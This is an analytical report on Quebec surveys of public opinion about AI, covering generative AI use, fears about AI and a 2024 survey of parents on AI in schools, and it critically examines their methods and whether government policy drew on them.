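These issues are a limited guide to what Quebecers would have answered about AI, because each differs from it in an important way. Nanotechnology and genomics are unfamiliar to many people and rarely visible in daily life, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. The main feature of opinion on both is the high share of "don't know" answers, which would probably be much lower for generative AI.

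The 2018 questionnaire used some connected devices as examples of AI, but a watch that counts steps raises few of the questions that a chatbot does, such as whether it will replace a translator or help a student cheat. AI can contribute to cyberattacks and breaches of data confidentiality, but both existed long before it. The slight fall in perceived risk from cyberattacks after 2022 doesn't show whether people thought AI was making them worse. None of the five covers jobs or dehumanised services, which were central to the 2018 questions.

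CIRANO has the data to check how well these issues substitute for AI, because respondents in each of the 2018 and 2025 surveys both rated the technologies and answered questions on AI. If those who saw a great risk in connected devices were also the most worried about AI, the trend for connected devices would offer some guidance for the years in between, but it would offer none if the two were barely related.

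### What the NETendances surveys found

Better evidence on current opinion comes from NETendances, a long-running series of surveys on digital technology by Université Laval's Académie de la transformation numérique (ATN). The ATN's *Une majorité d'internautes a de la difficulté à reconnaître l'intervention de l'intelligence* (2025) reports that 33% of Quebec's internet users had used generative AI in the 2024 survey. Université Laval's *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 52% a year later. The surveys sampled 1,234 people in 2024 and 993 in 2025, so the 19-point rise is far too large to be sampling error.

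People who used these tools also used them more often. In 2025, 54% of users used them at least once a week, up from 38% the year before. Multiplying these figures by the share of internet users who used the tools puts weekly use at about 28% of all internet users, up from about 13%. Université Laval describes this as a shift from curiosity to common use. Use did move in that direction, but more than seven in ten internet users still didn't use generative AI every week.

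These figures depend on people recognising AI when they use it. In the 2024 survey, 56% of adult internet users had difficulty telling whether an everyday technology relied on AI, and only one in ten felt they knew AI well. Some people who said they had never used generative AI may have read an AI-written summary in a search engine without noticing. Many owners of connected devices wouldn't know whether their own device uses AI, which is another reason not to treat the ratings for those devices as opinion on AI.

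Fears about AI are still common even as more people use it. In the 2025 survey, about 90% of people who knew of AI had at least one fear about it, according to the Académie de la transformation numérique's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). The most common were fraud (58%) and false news (57%), and 50% feared a loss of human skills. The Barometer covers disinformation, which is close to false news, and gives identity theft, which is close to fraud, as an example of a cyberattack. It has no issue similar to a loss of human skills.

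Many people who fear something about AI must also have used it. If 90% of those who know of AI have a fear, at most 10% of internet users have none. Even if that whole 10% were among the 52% who had used generative AI, at least 42% of internet users, or about four in five of those who had tried it, would still fear something about it.

The 90% is not comparable to the 35% who were worried about AI in 2018, so the two figures don't show that fear more than doubled. The 90% counts anyone with at least one specific fear, however mild, and someone may fear AI fraud without being worried about AI in general. Unlike the 2018 figure, it also excludes people who didn't know of AI.

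Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason people avoid the technology either. According to Université Laval's press release, among internet users who had heard of generative AI but never used it, 52% preferred dealing with humans, 52% saw no need for it, 47% had no interest in it, and 41% didn't want to share personal information. The preference for dealing with humans resembles the most common concern of 2018, that AI would dehumanise some services.

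## The 2024 survey of parents on AI in schools and what government did with the results

Quebec's education ministry commissioned Obvia, working with CIRANO, to measure how far parents would accept AI in schools. De Marcellis-Warin and Christophe Mondin, a research professional at both organisations, published the results in *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire* (August 2025). Of the 3,264 parents who answered, about two-thirds saw a high benefit in AI at school and a third saw a high risk. About eight in ten said yes to two tools described in the questionnaire.

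### How the survey reached parents

The survey opened in October 2024. Four parents' associations, including one for English-language school committees and one for private schools, shared the link through their networks. In December, the ministry tried to get more responses by mentioning the survey in a message to the heads of school service centres and school boards and in an internal message.

The sample is three times the size of the Barometer's, but the parents selected themselves by responding to open calls such as EPCAQ's *Invitation to participate in an online survey*. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, but that figure doesn't apply to a self-selected one. Parents who follow an association's news were more likely to see the link, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. The ministry's internal message may also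 have brought in some ministry staff. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link. The report doesn't describe any quotas or weighting.

The parents who answered seem to have used generative AI more than Quebec's internet users in general. Among these parents, 30.6% used it regularly, while the Académie de la transformation numérique's survey that year found that only 33% of internet users had ever tried it. Age may explain part of the difference, since few parents of schoolchildren are over 65. The answers also became outdated quickly, because use of generative AI rose sharply over the following year.

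De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin often refer to "parents who completed the survey", which is accurate. Obvia's *L'IA à l'école* (2026), a briefing note for public bodies, generalizes from them to report that about one parent in ten in Quebec firmly opposes AI in the classroom, but the survey can't support a figure for Quebec as a whole.

The same caution applies to a comparison with 2018. The parents' survey repeated the Barometer's question about familiarity with the term "artificial intelligence", with the same four answers. In 2018, 46% of adults said they knew what it was or knew precisely, compared with 82.9% of the parents in 2024. Familiarity surely rose after ChatGPT came out, but the 2018 survey used a weighted sample of all adults, while the parents in 2024 had volunteered for a survey about AI. Nobody can say how much of the 37-point gap is due to this difference in samples.

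### The benefits and risks parents rated

Parents rated how important six possible benefits were:

- identifying pupils in difficulty quickly and offering them tailored support
- following pupils' progress and adapting their workload
- helping pupils and parents with homework in real time
- giving an overview of a pupil's schooling and of what would help them reach their goals
- supporting pupils with disabilities or learning difficulties
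- helping teachers with some tasks so that they have more time for pupils

Parents rated quick identification of pupils in difficulty and support for pupils with disabilities as most important, and rated help with homework lower. The scale measured only importance, so a parent could rate support for pupils with disabilities as very important and still doubt that AI would provide it well.

For seven risks, parents judged both how likely each was and how serious it would be:

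- their child's school data become public
- the school records the data inaccurately
- a faulty analysis leads to misleading messages to parents
- a faulty analysis predicts that a struggling child will pass the year
- recommendations about further study ignore the child's wishes
- AI harms contact between pupils and school staff
- AI reduces teachers' autonomy and professional judgement

For each risk, between 65% and 75% of parents answered "possible" or "certain", and between 65% and 85% called it very or extremely serious. The "certain" answers are more telling, since few things are impossible. A quarter of parents were certain that AI would harm contact between pupils and staff, and a quarter that it would reduce teachers' autonomy. Another 42% answered "possible" on contact with pupils, which gives the 67% that Obvia highlights in its note. The worry about contact resembles the fear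 of dehumanised services in the 2018 Barometer.

Five of the seven risks are about school data and their analysis. None is about pupils using a chatbot to cheat or to avoid thinking for themselves, although Obvia's note warns of both. These may be the dangers parents see most often at home, but the survey didn't measure how much parents worry about them.

### How ratings became high, medium and low scores

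De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin gave each parent one score for benefits and one for risks, then divided each scale into three parts of equal width, so the number of parents in each part can differ greatly. If the scores were average ratings from 1 to 5, for example, each part would be 1.33 points wide and "high" would start at 3.67. A parent who rated every benefit "important" (4) would have a high benefit score, and one who rated them all "moderately important" (3) would have a medium one.

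Most parents (65.3%) had a high score on benefits. On risks, 32.8% had a high score, 61.2% a medium one and 5.9% a low one. Women and people living outside the Montreal and Quebec City areas were more likely to have a high risk score. Men and people with only primary or secondary schooling were more likely to have a low one.

It would be easy to conclude that twice as many parents saw a high benefit as a high risk, but the two scores aren't comparable. The risk score combines likelihood and severity, and the report doesn't give the formula. Suppose a parent rated every risk "possible" (4 out of 5) and "very serious" (4 out of 5). Adding or multiplying the ratings would give

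$$4 + 4 = 8 \quad \text{(scale from 2 to 10, high from 7.33)}$$

$$4 \times 4 = 16 \quad \text{(scale from 1 to 25, high from 17)}$$

The same ratings count as a high risk if they are added and a medium risk if they are multiplied. Most parents gave ratings of about this level, so the choice of formula could move many of them from one group to the other. The 61.2% with a medium score may well include parents who were seriously worried.

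### Whom parents trusted with school data

The survey then put eight yes-or-no questions about trust. The table shows the share who answered yes:

| Trust to... | Teachers | Schools | Government institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep school data secure | 77.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% |
| be transparent about how they use the data | 78% | 69.2% | 53% |
| develop fair technologies and services | not asked | 67.3% | 53% |

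Parents trusted teachers most and government institutions least on all three points. A majority still trusted government institutions on each point, so the report's summary is too strong when it states that parents have very little trust in them. Parents also trusted teachers equally on security and transparency, although the report claims that security earned more trust than transparency for every group.

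The worry about teachers' autonomy matters more because parents trust teachers. About 73% of parents turned to teachers with questions about education, compared with 38.2% who turned to the ministry. If AI weakened teachers' judgement, it would affect the people parents rely on most.

### The two scenarios

To test acceptance in specific cases, the questionnaire described a personalised tutoring app for pupils and a dashboard for teachers. The dashboard would help with daily tasks and analyse the class to spot learning problems. Parents said whether they agreed with each tool after reading its description, again after reading about its benefits, and a third time after reading about the safeguards.

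| Answer | Tutoring app, first | Tutoring app, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without reservations | 24.9% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 38.5% |
| No | 16.8% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Don't know | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The extra information mostly reassured parents who already supported the tools. Total support rose by only 60 parents for the tutoring app and 108 for the dashboard, while unreserved support rose by 400 and 514. Even at the end, more parents had reservations about the tutoring app than had none.

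De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin conclude that awareness and communication efforts strengthen support. That may be true, but every parent received the same favourable information, and no comparison group answered three times without it. Some parents may have dropped their reservations because they took the repeated question as a hint to change their answer. The published tables also omit the second of the three answers, so they don't show whether the benefits or the safeguards increased support. This matters for policy because safeguards cost more than a leaflet about benefits.

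### The parents who said no every time

In all, 356 parents (10.9%) answered no all six times. They were more likely than other parents to say they knew precisely what AI was, yet half had never used a generative AI tool. They were also more likely to live outside the Montreal and Quebec City areas and to have only primary or secondary schooling.

The report calls their answer an "inflexible no" and suggests that no effort to raise awareness or manage the risks would be enough for them. Six answers in one sitting can't establish that, because these parents read short descriptions of imaginary tools and the published results don't show what would have changed their minds. A right to opt out or a successful trial at their child's school might have satisfied some. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin accept that the refusal may be legitimate caution, but they still mainly recommend investing heavily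 in communication. If parents object because they don't trust those who hold the data, a better message from the same people may not help much.

Distrust was common in this group. Of the 258 parents who answered no to all eight trust questions, 241 (93%) also rejected both tools every time. Among the other 3,006 parents, 115 (4%) did so. Part of this difference may come from parents who clicked "no" all the way down the page. Others may have disliked AI from the start and said they distrusted everyone involved for that reason.

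### Do people accept AI when its benefits outweigh its risks?

The report starts from the principle that people accept a technology if it brings more benefits than risks, and that trust and communication shift this balance. The results loosely fit this principle, since most parents saw a high benefit and most said yes to AI in schools.

A high perceived risk did not rule out acceptance either. At the end of the tutoring scenario, 18.4% of parents said no or didn't know. Even if all of them came from the 32.8% with a high risk score, another 14.4% of parents must have seen a high risk and still said yes. That is at least 44% of the high-risk group:

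$$\frac{32.8 - 18.4}{32.8} = 44\%$$

The principle can explain these parents' answers by assuming that they saw even greater benefits, but unless someone checks that assumption, it could explain any answer. A test would compare the benefits and risks each parent perceived, on the same scale, and see whether the difference predicted who said yes. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin have the answers needed to attempt this, but their published report does not include it. They mention regressions on the parents who always said no but do not give the coefficients.

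The results for those parents suggest that trust does more than adjust the balance between risks and benefits. Only 26.7% of them had the lowest benefit score, and about one in five rated each risk both certain and extremely serious, but 67.7% trusted nobody with school data. Many of them may have decided out of distrust, without weighing risks against benefits. The report calls trust the keystone of acceptability, which fits these figures better than its opening principle does. In the Barometer's mining model, benefits had a larger estimated effect than trust, so the relative importance of the two may differ between issues.

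### What government commissioned and circulated

A government can use a survey by commissioning it, circulating its results or citing them as grounds for a decision. The ministry commissioned the parents' survey, and three of its staff helped check the questionnaire.

The ministry also had an interest in the survey's results. In its ethical guidance for schools, *Recommandations éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle en éducation*, Vallerand (2026) reports that the ministry's centre of expertise on AI in education has worked on an AI system to prevent pupils from dropping out. Vallerand notes that a system using pupils' grades to target support might not need consent, because schools already collect grades for that purpose. Parents might therefore have no individual say over such a system, which makes it more important to survey their views and makes the survey's unrepresentative sample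 a bigger problem.

The government has circulated results from both surveys. It hosts de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin's report on its server, and the chief scientist's website has slides on the 2018 Barometer, *Intelligence artificielle et impacts sur l'emploi*. The slides are from 27 March 2019, though their web address suggests 2023. They have the same title as a talk listed in *Le Québec face à l'intelligence artificielle* (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2019), the programme of a breakfast for parliamentarians at Quebec's National Assembly. Pierre Fitzgibbon, then the economy minister, opened the event. De Marcellis-Warin had seven minutes to speak, and the programme set aside about fifty more for discussion.

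In that short slot, de Marcellis-Warin had slides on job fears, willingness to retrain and the public's priorities for government. Her slides also compared the Brookfield Institute's forecast, equivalent to 1.73 million jobs in Quebec, with a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of jobs in the United States. Parliamentarians therefore had a chance to learn from the survey's leader what the public wanted, and a minister was also on the programme. The programme doesn't show what any of them did with the information.

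Obvia's 2026 briefing note again presented the parents' results to public bodies, but only some of them. It reports the high benefit score, the risks and the one in ten who always said no. It leaves out the roughly eight in ten who said yes to each tool, so an official who read only the note would think parents were more negative than the survey found. It also recommends that public bodies commission more studies on AI in schools. The advice is reasonable, but Obvia carries out such studies and would benefit if public bodies followed it.

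### The search for a decision that cites the surveys

The ministry's guide for teachers, *L'utilisation pédagogique, éthique et légale de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024), came out too early to use the results of the parents' survey. The minister's announcement, *Le ministre Drainville diffuse un guide sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, lists the guide's three criteria as pedagogical relevance, ethical principles and legal obligations.

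The 2026 ethical guidance is the most likely place for a citation, because it came out after the survey and Obvia coordinated its drafting. Vallerand covers several of the same concerns, including teachers' professional judgement and the social acceptability of AI. But the guidance's reference list includes neither the parents' survey nor the Barometer. It cites academic research and bodies such as UNESCO, UNICEF and the OECD. Most of its dated sources are from 2024 or earlier, so Obvia's team may have written much of the guidance before the parents' results came out.

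The guidance also classes surveys as "consultation", which is cheap but has little ethical effect on how an AI system develops. It rates regular work with a small group of users and specialists as the most effective way to involve people. By that standard, the ministry's survey was a weak way of giving parents influence. The ministry's *Fiche d'évaluation d'impacts éthiques dans le cadre du développement d'un système IA* (2026), a form for assessing AI systems, takes its structure from the government's ten principles for responsible AI, not from parents' answers.

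Outside education, the report that the surveys are most likely to have influenced is *Prêt pour l'IA*, in which the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec recommended a framework law on AI in February 2024. The parents' survey had not yet begun, so only the Barometer could have informed it. A thematic file from the Conseil (2024) lists de Marcellis-Warin and the president of a union federation as the two people in charge of a working group. She could have raised the Barometer's findings there, but her role isn't evidence that they affected the recommendations. Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024), a short summary of the report, mentions no CIRANO survey, though a summary of that length might well omit one.

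No Quebec government decision on AI can therefore be traced to either survey. The surveys may still have influenced policy without being cited, because the same people were involved at several stages. Lyse Langlois, Obvia's director general, spoke at the 2019 breakfast, sat on the expert committee for the parents' survey and advised on the 2026 guidance. If she or her colleagues did use the findings this way, outsiders could not check which ones they used or whether they mentioned how the survey had recruited its parents.
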